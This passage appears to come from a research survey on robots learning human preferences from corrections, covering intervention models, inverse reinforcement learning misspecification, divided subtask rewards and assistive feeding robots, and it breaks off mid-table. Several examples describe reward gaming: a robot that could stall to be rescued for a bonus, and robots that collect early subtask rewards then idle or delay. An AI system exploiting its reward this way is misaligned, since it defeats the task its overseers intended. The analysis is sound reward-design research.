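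If the pattern holds, a correction is weaker evidence of failure when the robot is competent. By these averages, a supervisor of the competent robot would correct about 16 failures and 5 successes, so nearly a quarter of the corrections would be unnecessary. For the other robot, the share would be under 1%. Wang and colleagues consider unnecessary corrections fairly harmless because the person still moves the shape to the right hole. That is reasonable when the robot is learning where to put things, but a method that treats every correction as better than the robot's plan would learn from an unnecessary correction that a good movement was flawed.

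If people become stricter as a robot improves over several months, they will step in earlier. Software that assumes a fixed threshold for correction may then wrongly infer that their preferences have changed.

Many methods also assume that people balance precision against effort, so a harder push should mean a more precise correction. The study found only a weak correlation between effort and precision, at 0.17 to 0.18 in two of the six groups and below 0.07 in the other four. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the assumption, but correlations this weak are little reason to program software to treat a strong push as more reliable than a gentle one.

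### Stalled progress and clumsy corrections

A common model assumes that people decide whether to step in based only on the current moment, taking over if the robot's action is much worse than the best one available. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared this model with the behaviour of eight participants who were familiar with operating robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, and could take control with a 3D mouse. The data covered about 2,000 trajectories and 200,000 steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of those steps.

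To judge these steps, the researchers trained a separate policy to do each task well. Its value function, V, estimates how close the robot is to success. The quality of the robot's current action turned out to be almost the same whether or not the person stepped in. The difference was in the robot's progress over the last k steps:

progress = V(now) − V(k steps ago)

Suppose V is 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 over six steps, and k is 3. Progress is 0.10 at step 4, 0.05 at step 5 and −0.01 at step 6. A model that predicts an intervention when progress falls below 0.02 will predict one at step 6, although the robot's last action was only slightly worse than the two before it. In the study, people typically took over after V had levelled off or fallen, and this pattern held for every participant and task.

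The researchers fitted the window and the threshold to part of the human data and tested the model on the rest. It predicted 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its predicted interventions were right. The model based on single actions predicted 45% of these moments, and 11% of its predictions were right. Stalled progress is therefore the better predictor, but most of what makes people intervene remains unexplained.

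Teegavarapu and colleagues report that participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the briefing described their job in those words, they may partly have been following instructions.

The tasks also had only one measure of success. A mug that moves steadily over a laptop makes good progress by that measure, so the model would not predict an objection. It could predict one if V included the person's dislike of the route, since V would then fall as the mug approached the laptop, much as in the falling-value model of corrections.

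The corrections were often poor. The researchers scored each action by how long success would take after it, relative to the best action in the same situation, so a score of 3 means three times as long. Corrections averaged 3.16, while full demonstrations averaged 1.91. After 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from success than before. This fits the earlier finding that only 52 to 70% of corrections improved on the robot's own action.

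These scores may be harsh. They measure only speed, so someone who lifts an object slowly to be careful scores badly, and a 3D mouse may be harder to use well than a hand on the arm. But the figures matter for any method that treats corrections as reliable. If a correction points the right way 60% of the time, one correction raises the probability of the right conclusion from 0.5 to 0.6, and it takes eight independent corrections that agree to pass 0.95. Software that assumes corrections are right 95% of the time reaches 0.95 after the first.

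### Using corrections as hints

Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, uses corrections as hints about what to try. The robot learns by trial and error from a separate signal that shows whether it completed the task, and it gets a small bonus for actions like the person's.

The method uses two critics, which are learned estimates of the total reward that will follow an action:

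Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_hint(s, a) ← r + b + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and b is the bonus, which is zero unless the person was in control. The discount rate γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy favours actions with a high Q_hint and also copies the person's actions to a small degree.

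Without the second critic, the robot could have a reason to get stuck and wait to be rescued. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bonus is 0.5. If a single critic included the bonus in its estimates of future reward, the robot's last action before a takeover could gain 0.45 and the one before that about 0.41, even though these actions made the person step in. Q-OIL always takes its estimate of future reward from the task critic, so these actions gain nothing from the bonus.

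As the robot improves and people intervene less, steps with a bonus become a smaller share of the data. The task reward then mostly determines what the robot learns, so bad advice early in training should not permanently limit its performance.

The clearest test compared Q-OIL with the same method without the bonus, on a pair of real arms controlled by a pretrained robot model.

| | Q-OIL | Without the bonus |
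|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, success rate | 50% | 0% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube, success rate | 70% | 30% |
| Bottle task, share of training time under human control | 18% | 25% |
| Coffee task, share of training time under human control | 11% | 24% |

The coffee task had only ten test attempts per method. On three tasks with a single real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50% higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort, although one person supplied all the corrections. It also did best when four people supervised six methods in simulation.

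Q-OIL tolerates clumsy corrections because it doesn't use them to define the goal, but for the same reason it cannot learn a preference that the task reward leaves out. Once the person stops objecting to the route over the laptop, only the slight copying and whatever remains of the bonus discourage the robot from returning to it. A robot that has to learn what the person wants still needs a model of how those wishes lead to corrections.

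### Two explanations for a late pull

Suppose an arm moves a mug towards a laptop at 10 cm per second, and the person always pulls it away when 10 cm remain. They may be comfortable with anything beyond 10 cm and react immediately. Or they may want a gap of 30 cm and take two seconds to react:

distance at the pull = preferred distance − speed × reaction time

Both explanations fit every pull at this speed, no matter how many the robot records. Software that ignores reaction time will learn a gap of 10 cm, and the person who wanted 30 cm will have to keep pulling.

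The robot could test the two explanations by moving at 5 cm per second. The first still predicts a pull at 10 cm, while the second predicts one at 20 cm. But this test assumes that the preferred distance and the reaction time are the same at both speeds. A pull at 20 cm would also fit someone who reacts immediately and has an unusual preference for more room around a slow arm than a fast one. The software can't rule out this possibility without an assumption about what people are like.

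Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π that results:

p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. Here are four explanations of the same late pulls.

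| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tries to do well, but reacts slowly | Dislikes the mug near the laptop |
| Tries to do badly, and reacts slowly | Likes the mug near the laptop |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for whatever the person actually does |
| Acts out of habit, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |

More observations do not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A robot that guesses among these rewards also takes a serious risk, because whatever it does, its loss would be at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

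When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The explanations in the last two rows of the table contain little more than the policy itself, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The second row reverses the planner and the reward of the first, which takes only a few extra symbols. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

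The explanation in the first row is probably longer than those in the last two, since it has to describe human errors in detail, such as how much slower someone reacts when they are tired. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short.

They illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls. She may be trying to win money and judging the odds from her cards. Or she may be trying to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. Her call fits both explanations, but someone who could inspect her reasoning, and was confident of understanding it, could tell which was right.

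The proof applies to an observer who assumes nothing about people, so it doesn't show that methods of learning from corrections fail, since they all make some assumptions. But it does show that their conclusions depend on assumptions that behaviour alone can never fully confirm, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does.

### How much a wrong model matters

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out mathematically which errors the standard models of a person can tolerate when there is unlimited data. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. With the Boltzmann-rational model, the software still ranks all policies correctly if the engineer gets β wrong. If the person follows some other rule, the software still finds the best policy, as long as the person is most likely to choose the best action in every state.

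People who regularly react late do not meet that condition, nor do people who plan in subtasks and overlook the direct route. None of the standard models allows for a wrong discount rate or a wrong idea of how actions change the world.

The 2022 analysis counted a learned reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the size of the error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in the opposite order. It proved that an error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a reward error of 0.5 or close to it.

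An invented example shows why such a small mistake can matter. Suppose the software assumes a discount rate of 0.90. One reward gives no points for passing through a certain spot, which takes the arm a single step. Another gives 900 points for entering the spot and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a rate of 0.90, the later loss counts as 900, so the two cancel and both rewards predict the same behaviour. At 0.91, the loss counts as 910, so each visit loses 10 points. If the software learned the second reward and the robot later planned with the slightly different rate, it would go far out of its way to avoid a harmless spot.

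Wrong beliefs about how actions change the world cause the same kind of problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends that result to every policy that can be worked out from the values of the best actions.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to wrong inferences. If someone prefers the left side of the table by a margin of 0.004, the Boltzmann-rational formula with β = 1 gives a 50.1% chance of choosing it. A slight error in estimating that chance would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate's scale doesn't measure the strength of a preference, so this would count as a complete reversal even though the person hardly cares. Their theorems describe the worst case, which may be far from the typical one.

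Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which better models of people reliably give better rewards. They also found a bad worst case, but it required someone whose behaviour was distorted at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under two assumptions, they proved that

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average gap between real and assumed behaviour

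where c describes how sharply the person's choices depend on the weights. Halving the gap in the model of the person halves the largest possible error. The same applies to a wrong discount rate, since a small mistake there causes only a small gap in behaviour.

One assumption is that a single set of weights fits the data best, which rules out pairs of rewards like those in the spot example. The other is roughly that once raising a weight starts to make an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the second assumption fails.

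They also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The software had to infer the landing pad's position from how people flew. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed too early, so software that assumed a near-perfect pilot put the pad in the wrong place. The error shrank smoothly as the researchers made the assumed pilot more like the real ones.

This is encouraging, but the software had only one number to infer. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many rewards fit the data equally well. The two results are compatible, and a home robot probably falls somewhere between them. With a short list of features, fewer strange rewards can happen to fit the data, but the list is more likely to lack the feature the person cares about.

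An ordinary human error can still lead to serious mistakes if the software doesn't model it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared software that knew how a person's choices departed from the ideal with software that always assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. The wrong assumption harmed the software's inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, one simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and went to a nearby reward because a better one was out of sight. The software that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

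Software can also be wrong about what the person could have done. For example, it may assume that a shopper rejected cheaper peanuts when the shopper never noticed them. Freedman and colleagues divided such errors into five classes and simulated 24 cases of each. In the table, reaching the goal is worth 2, and a negative loss means the error happened to help.

| Where the best choice appears | The software's list of choices | Average loss |
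|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Lacks some of the person's choices | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Has all the person's choices and more | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Lacks some and adds others | 0.00 |
| Only on the software's list | Has all the person's choices and more | 0.23 |
| Only on the software's list | Lacks some and adds others | 2.06 |

Someone in a chair may be able to push the arm from only one side, while the software assumes they could have pushed it from any side. The fourth row of the table covers cases where the best push was out of reach. The fifth covers cases where the person could also have moved the laptop, but the software does not count that as a choice. Freedman and colleagues conclude that a long list of possible choices is safer than a short one. They tested only demonstrations, so the losses for pushes could be different.

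### Assumptions, questions and learned models

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a reason to look for a few modest assumptions. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. In the case of the late pull, suppose the engineer assumes that people react within one second. At 10 cm per second, the preferred distance must then be between 10 and 20 cm. This range is narrow enough to be useful, but it excludes the person who wants 30 cm and needs two seconds to react. An assumption based on students who move quickly could be wrong for the people an assistive robot is meant to help.

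The robot could also ask questions. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it check its list of choices with the person when a choice looks implausible. Zhu and colleagues' question about how late someone stepped in would help distinguish slow reactions from tolerance. The robot might learn more from asking "Was that too close, or about right?" once than from dozens of pulls.

Answers to questions also need interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions changed what people said about their own values, and that people failed to notice their own biases. Designers whose software treats the answers as accurate are assuming that people know what they want and say so. This is a much weaker assumption than that people behave perfectly, and probably a better one, but it will sometimes be wrong.

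A third reply is that software can learn how people make mistakes. According to Hong and colleagues, Rohin Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases. It is easier when researchers already know the goal, because any difference between the goal and the behaviour must then come from the person's planning.

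Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted a model that predicts interventions from stalled progress. In simulation, it ranked six learning methods in the same order as real people's corrections did, whereas the model based on single actions did not. The stalled-progress model can therefore help researchers choose a method before testing it on people. It is less useful for interpreting one person's intervention, because more than four in five of the interventions it predicted were wrong.

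### What evidence would settle the matter

Participants in both user studies were told what the robot should achieve, so nobody could disagree with the robot about how to do the task. A better test would begin with people's own preferences. Participants could first compare recordings of a robot carrying a mug along different routes, with plenty of time to decide. They would then supervise a real arm and correct it by hand.

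The researchers would vary the arm's speed, its success rate and how much of it the person could reach, and would sometimes give the person something else to do. Eye tracking would show when people were watching, and a simple test, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, would measure their reaction time separately. Each participant would supervise both a competent and an incompetent robot that needed the same number of corrections, to separate the effect of expectations from that of workload.

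Three programs would then learn from the same corrections. One would use the standard Boltzmann-rational model, another would include each person's measured delay and attention, and a third would also ask a question after some corrections. The test would be how often each learned reward picked the route the person preferred in new recordings.

If all three did about equally well, engineers could keep the standard model despite its flaws. If the second did clearly better, robots would need to measure how each person reacts before learning from their corrections. If only the third did well, robots would use corrections mainly to decide when to ask.

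## Whether dividing the reward improves learning

The software records what it infers from a correction in a reward, which can be one score or several. Separate scores can cover subtasks, such as fetching the mug and clearing the table, or aspects of the robot's behaviour, such as speed, care and tidiness. Most of the recent experiments support some division, but they trained robots by trial and error or from ratings of videos, not from people's corrections.

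### Rewarding each subtask

StructRL, the system that gives no credit for closing a lunch box until the food is inside, trains vision-language-action models by trial and error in simulated kitchens. A language model first reads the command and lists the subtasks and the order they need. The robot then earns a reward for each subtask once, provided it has completed everything that has to come before:

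reward for a subtask = 0.6 / (1 + T / T_d)

Here T is the time since the last rewarded subtask, and T_d is the average time people took in demonstrations. A robot that matches this average earns 0.3, and one that takes twice as long earns 0.2. Finishing the whole task earns another 2.

On 16 kitchen tasks, Yin and colleagues raised one robot model's success rate from 38.6% to 49.1% by rewarding subtasks. The best of three methods that rewarded only the finished task reached 41.5%. Most of the gain came from adding a fixed reward for each subtask, which raised success from 41.3% to 47.4%. Enforcing the order of subtasks added only 1.3 percentage points. The training hardly helped with new combinations of subtasks. On 16 long tasks left out of training, the success rate was 4.8%, compared with 3.5% for the original model.

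They also compared StructRL with Robometer, a model that watches the robot and estimates its progress as a single number. On ten tabletop tasks, StructRL succeeded 96.6% of the time and Robometer 94.2%. The difference may not come from dividing the reward, because StructRL read the exact positions of objects from the simulator while Robometer had only images. *RoboLongR* (2026) points out that estimated progress does not establish that the robot completed the earlier steps. Better images would not necessarily fix this weakness of a single progress score.

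*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. A language model wrote a separate reward for each step of a task. The researchers either activated one step's reward at a time or added all the rewards together throughout. The table shows average success on three sets of simulated tasks.

| | One step's reward at a time | All the rewards at once |
|---|---|---|
| Robot knows which step it is on | 67.8% | 42.8% |
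| Robot does not know | 46.9% | 40.2% |

Dividing the reward helped much more when the robot was also told its current step. Without that information, the undivided reward did better on one of the three sets (53.0% compared with 46.4%). This fits HIRL, where a record of progress made the most difference for a simulated car that could not otherwise distinguish two stages. The divided reward also included a bonus for completing each step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the reward.

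Rewarding a robot only when it finishes a subtask may not be enough for a beginner, since a robot that almost never finishes subtasks receives almost no rewards. Across 75 tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that such rewards raised average success only from 8.8% to 11.8%. Their robots started with no skills, whereas the model in the StructRL experiment already completed more than a third of its tasks.

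### How fine the division should be

Yin and colleagues varied the number of rewarded steps while keeping the robot model and training settings the same.

| Average rewarded steps per task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (only the finished task) | 40.2% |
| 1 | 45.9% |
| 2.4 | 49.1% |
| 5 | 50.4% |
| 10 | 46.6% |
| 14 | 44.1% |
| 29 | 43.6% |
| 52 | 37.6% |

For a task such as putting leftovers in the fridge, the best setting rewarded events such as grasping the chicken and dropping it into the bowl. The most finely divided setting replaced each of these events with ten or eleven checkpoints, many of which marked smaller and smaller distances between the gripper and the food. This worked worse than giving no intermediate rewards. Planning methods can have a similar problem. In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026), a simulated robot succeeded 6% of the time when it planned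 through 25 tiny subgoals and 96% when it covered the same distance with five larger ones.

Part of the harm came from timing. With five steps per task, Yin and colleagues moved nearly all the rewards earlier, so that the robot received credit during a grasp, for example, rather than after it. A robot can earn an early reward with a grasp that is about to fail. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%, although the subtasks and their order had not changed.

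The rest of the explanation is that the rewards add up. Suppose a robot can pick up a mug in two ways. Holding it by the rim is easy, and the robot always gets through four-fifths of the checkpoints, but it can never put the mug down. Holding it by the handle is harder, and the robot fails before the first checkpoint half the time and completes the task the other half. Each checkpoint is worth 0.3 and finishing is worth 2, as in StructRL at the demonstrators' pace.

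| Checkpoints | Average reward, rim | Average reward, handle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | ½ × (1.5 + 2) = 1.75 |
| 50 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | ½ × (15 + 2) = 8.5 |
| 50, with their total capped at 1.5 | 1.5 | ½ × (1.5 + 2) = 1.75 |

Five checkpoints give the robot an incentive to learn the handle grip, but with 50, it gets more reward from a grip that never finishes the task. The cap restores the incentive to finish.

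How the software applies the cap also matters. If it stops giving checkpoint rewards at 1.5, the last 45 checkpoints give the robot no guidance. If it instead shrinks each reward to 0.03, every checkpoint adds to the reward, and the rim grip earns 1.2 while the handle grip still earns 1.75.

In the experiment with 14 steps per task, a cap raised success from 44.1% to 47.7%, recovering more than half of the drop from the peak. Even StructRL's normal rewards had a related problem, in which some robots collected rewards for the early subtasks and then stood idle until time ran out.

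As another safeguard, *IG-RFT* (2026) rewards changes in a measure of overall progress. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the total depends only on how far the robot got, not on the number of checkpoints along the way. Software that learns from the absence of corrections may need a similar limit, because if every uncorrected second counted as a small reward, a robot could earn more by delaying than by bringing the coffee.

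### Letting people name what they are judging

A robot can complete every subtask and still be rough or careless. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) divide the reward by aspect in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. A person watches two recordings side by side and picks the better one on each of several aspects, which they can name themselves. For example, the robot might drop a slice of toast from its spatula in one recording and deliver it safely in the other, but with its gripper, which is unhygienic. If the person could only say which recording was better overall, they would have to weigh hygiene against safe delivery, and the software would have no record of how they weighed them.

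A neural network learns to score any recording on any named aspect, by applying the Boltzmann-rational formula to one aspect at a time. Because the aspect's name is an input, the network can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing. The policy then trains on all the recordings, and the instruction for each recording includes its scores, such as 0.5 for speed and −2.1 for hygiene. When the robot is in use, the instruction contains the scores the person wants.

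The researchers tested four tasks on a real arm, with 20 attempts per method.

| Task | Separate aspects | One overall preference | Copying demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 77% | 68% |
| Putting toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 15% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 33% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 31% |

The two kinds of preference learning used about the same number of labels, except in the shorts task, where matching the number would have taken too long. The cube task favors separate aspects almost by design, because a label of "better overall" doesn't indicate which bowl someone wants this time. Without that task, the averages are still 73% and 39%. But in a simulated task with two objects, the gap was small (84% compared with 79%) and within the margin of error.

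Each separate label also took a little over half as long to collect as an overall preference, because one viewing of the recordings produced several labels. For the toast, people gave about five labels per pair of recordings, so labelling a pair takes roughly 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference. The method therefore saves time only if the extra labels are useful.

The rewards learned from separate aspects of the task also seemed to change at the right moments. In one recording of a robot setting a table, the scores changed as it placed each plate, the cup and the cutlery. The reward learned from overall preferences instead jumped near the end, when the robot had not just finished an important step. This is only one example, and the researchers had chosen aspects such as "quality of placement of cup", which already divide the task into subtasks.

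In the toast task, people were free to choose the aspects and came up with 41 different labels, but the researchers fixed the aspects in advance for the other three real tasks. The method also needed between 239 and 325 pairs of recordings per task, which is a lot to ask of a user.

### Finding subtasks in the shape of a reward

Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, let the division come from the data. Their software works from videos of people steering a simulated robot through a task, 25 videos for most tasks:

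1. It describes each frame by the objects in view and the distances between them, leaving out the robot.
2. A neural network turns each description into a point, and training puts similar stages of different videos close together.
3. The reward is higher the closer the current point is to the average end point of the videos.
4. Wherever this reward changes sharply, the software marks the end of a subtask.

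It then trains a new reward and a separate policy for each subtask, and runs the policies in turn. When a robot puts shoes in a box, for instance, the reward rises in steps as the scene changes. On three long tasks, the boundaries between subtasks closely matched the endings the simulator recorded.

The table compares GORDON's success rates with those of rewards that engineers wrote by hand using exact information from the simulator.

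| Simulated task | GORDON | Hand-written, undivided | Hand-written, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching objects to regions | 91.2% | 81.3% | Not tested |
| Taking out an umbrella | 92.5% | 100% | Not tested |
| Putting rubbish in a bin | 98.8% | 100% | Not tested |
| Putting an item in a drawer | 95.0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Putting shoes in a box | 81.5% | 0% | 68.7% |
| Taking shoes out of a box | 56.2% | 0% | 41.2% |
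| Emptying a container | 64.8% | 0% | 23.8% |

On the four long tasks, dividing the hand-written reward raised average success from 0% to 49.0%, and GORDON reached 74.4%. The divided versions also benefited from a separate policy for each subtask and a motion planner that moved the arm into position between subtasks. The experiment therefore supports dividing the whole learning problem, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dividing the reward.

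Dividing the reward was not enough on its own. GORDON also gives a bonus when a learned detector classifies a subtask as complete. When Protopapa and colleagues removed this bonus on the shoe-packing task, the success rate fell from 81.5% to 0%.

GORDON's main limitation for personal preferences is how it defines reward. The reward measures how close the objects are to their final arrangement and ignores the robot's motion, so it does little to make the robot carry a mug around a laptop rather than over it.

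### The case against stated levels

Robots may not need explicit levels. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) found in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* that most of the benefit of hierarchical learning came from better exploration, and that simpler methods could explore about as well. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) still treats the need for explicit levels as an open question, and presents a single policy that predicts an intermediate goal together with the next action.

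Results from large robot models, including those trained on corrections, strengthen this argument. The model in *π0.5* (2025) normally outputs its next subtask before acting. When the researchers switched this step off, the model still came second among the versions they compared. It did significantly worse when they also removed the subtask examples from its training. Subtasks may therefore matter more as training examples than as instructions while the robot is working.

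Most models that work without a planner still fail at long tasks. In *LADDER* (2026), an end-to-end policy succeeded on 85.4% of tasks with one subgoal, 26.9% with two and none with five. Accumulated risk alone doesn't explain this drop. If each subgoal had an independent 85.4% chance of success, the policy would have completed about 73% of tasks with two subgoals and 45% with five.

In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) measured how much a planner helps. On long tasks, a robot model succeeded 25.3% of the time alone, 40.6% with a simple planner and 67.1% with the best one. On short tasks, the simple planner made no difference. Hu and colleagues accept that a perfect robot model would hardly need a planner, but they expect future models to be reliable only on short commands.

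These results concern how a robot chooses its actions, not how its reward is built. StructRL divides only the reward, and the model it trains receives a single command for the whole task. An engineer could therefore remove explicit levels from the robot's control and keep them in its reward.

A more serious objection is that a fixed division may not suit the person. StructRL's language model receives only the command, so everyone who gives the same command gets the same subtasks in the same order. If someone likes their coffee poured at the table, a list that puts pouring before carrying would give the robot no credit for doing it that way. Apart from personal preference, the choice of division also affects how often the robot succeeds. StructRL's success rate fell from 49.1% to 45.7% when a weaker language model drew up the subtasks.

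Letting people overrule the default would help. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can take its subtasks from a learned planner or a person, or work without them. It is probably sensible for a language model to supply the steps that nearly everyone shares, such as opening a box before filling it, and for the person to name the aspects and the optional order that matter to them.

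Errors at one level can also spread to another. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the lower level takes each subtask as its command, so if the upper level chooses coffee instead of water, more skilful movement only makes the robot more likely to deliver the wrong drink. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates when the software misjudged whether a step was complete. The rate fell from 94.0% with no errors to 66.0% when the software rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it accepted 30% of incomplete ones. A robot can retry a step that the software wrongly rejected, but after a wrong acceptance it moves on to a step it is not ready for.

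However, stated levels make some of these errors easier to repair. When the researchers undid part of a robot's work, the robot recovered 76.0% of the time if its software rechecked which step the robot was on, and 1.5% of the time if the software did not.

### Testing divided rewards with one person's corrections

Nobody in these experiments taught a robot a divided reward by pushing its arm. StructRL and GORDON learned what counts as progress without user feedback, and the people in the study by Torne and colleagues judged recordings afterwards. The natural baseline for such a test is Mehta and Losey's neural network, which learns one undivided reward from physical corrections and other input.

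Dividing the reward could easily make learning worse when there are so few data. Twenty corrections spread over five subtasks leave four for each. Someone who never wants a full mug near the laptop might have to teach the robot this separately for fetching, pouring and serving. Sharing some weights between subtasks would avoid the repetition, but the software would then need a way to determine which preferences to share.

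In an experiment, about 30 people could each decide how they want a robot arm to set a table, including the drinks, the order and the way the arm moves. Each person would correct a real arm 40 times and say after each correction whether they objected to the subtask, its timing or the movement. The arm would follow preset behaviour, so that no learning method could influence the corrections. Researchers would then train five reward models of similar size on the same data, with the same planner and the same cap on subtask rewards.

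| Reward | Purpose of including it |
|---|---|
| One score | Baseline |
| One score, with the current and completed subtasks as inputs | Tests whether knowing the subtask is enough |
| Separate scores, with a language model's division | Tests a standard division |
| Separate scores, divided where a learned reward changes sharply | Tests a division found in the data |
| Separate scores, with the person's own division | Tests whether personal divisions are worth the effort |

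Each divided reward would be trained twice, once with the person's explanations and once without. The difference between the two versions would show how much harm comes from assigning corrections to the wrong level.

After 5, 10, 20 and 40 corrections, the arm would set a new table with the laptop somewhere else, and people would rate the results without knowing which reward produced them. The researchers would also count unwanted side effects, such as the arm no longer going round the laptop after someone asked for water instead of coffee. They would include the time people spent naming subtasks and aspects in the effort of teaching the arm.

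The second reward in the table, a single score that includes the current step, is the most important control. Robots in the RoboStep experiment did much better when they were given the current step, so this reward might work as well as any of the divided ones.

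## Whether the methods serve assisted people at home

Most experiments on learning from corrections used simulated people or healthy volunteers, and researchers often assigned the volunteers their preferences. People who need an assistive robot may be unable to push its arm, may tire quickly, and may share the robot with a carer. Several teams have tested robots with disabled or older people, but in most of these tests the users directed the robot or changed its settings themselves, so it did not have to infer a reward from corrections.

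### Feeding robots in everyday settings

About 3.5 million people in the United States need help with eating, according to *WAFFLE* (2025), and being fed by a carer can make them anxious or self-conscious. Robots have helped people eat at home for some years. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), a man in a wheelchair used a robot to feed himself yogurt at home, controlling it by moving a cursor with a head tracker and clicking a one-button mouse. Eight other people with motor impairments used the robot in a laboratory.

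*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, reports tests of a robot arm that mounts on a wheelchair or table. Six people with motor impairments each used it to eat a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. One of them, who had helped design the system, then used it at home for five days and ten meals. Nanavati explains in the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) that laboratory studies hold the rest of the meal constant, so they miss things that can happen in real meals, such as the user coughing or getting drawn into a conversation, or food falling off the fork.

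Users control the arm through a web page, using whatever assistive technology they already have. They pick a piece of food in the camera image, and at any stage they can pause the robot, go back or redirect it. The robot doesn't have to work out which level of the task a correction concerns, because picking a different piece of food changes the subtask and retrying a movement changes only how the robot carries it out. Most users rated the system better than a carer for independence and control, although someone else still had to set it up and cut the food.

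In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who need help with eating what they would want to adjust. Many answers depended on the situation. For example, a button might be better than a spoken command while watching television, and the arm should move out of the way after each bite when eating with others. Two of the 21, who were also co-authors, then ate three meals each at home with the researchers' robot. One leans forward to take a bite, while the other can barely move their head and needs the robot to place food inside their mouth. The second person also created their own signal, holding their mouth open for longer, because opening it to talk would otherwise have set off the robot.

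Users can request other changes in ordinary language. A language model converts each request into a change to the robot's plan, and the software checks the change before using it. Both users reported more control over their meals than with a human carer.

These results are promising for users' independence, but only three people used the two recent systems at home, and all three had helped develop the robot they used. The studies also do not show whether a robot could have learned the same preferences from corrections.

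### When someone cannot push or react quickly

A person who cannot push an arm may still be able to speak, press a switch or move their head. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 11 older adults directed a commercial feeding robot by voice. *WAFFLE* uses wearable sensors to pick up head movements, chewing and speech, and estimates when the person is ready for the next bite, so they don't have to signal deliberately. Its tests included two people with motor impairments. These signals can show when someone wants food, but not how they want the arm to move.

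If intervening takes more effort than the software assumes, the software will misinterpret a person's failure to intervene. In MILE's model, the probability that a person intervenes is Φ(gain − c), where c is the effort required. Suppose the robot carries a mug over a laptop. The gain from intervening is 1.5 for someone who minds this and 0 for someone who does not, and both cases are initially equally likely.

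| Effort, c | Chance that someone who minds steps in | Probability that the person minds, after five trips without an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

If c is really 3 but the engineer has set it to 1, the software will assign a probability close to 100% that the person approves, even though their silence is very weak evidence of approval. The engineer could estimate c separately for each user, or lower its real value by providing an easy-to-press switch.

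Comparing recordings needs no strength, but it can still be exhausting. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis to watch videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen. Participants expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced what it was doing. Each person used three methods:

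| Method | Average time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Comments in their own words | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
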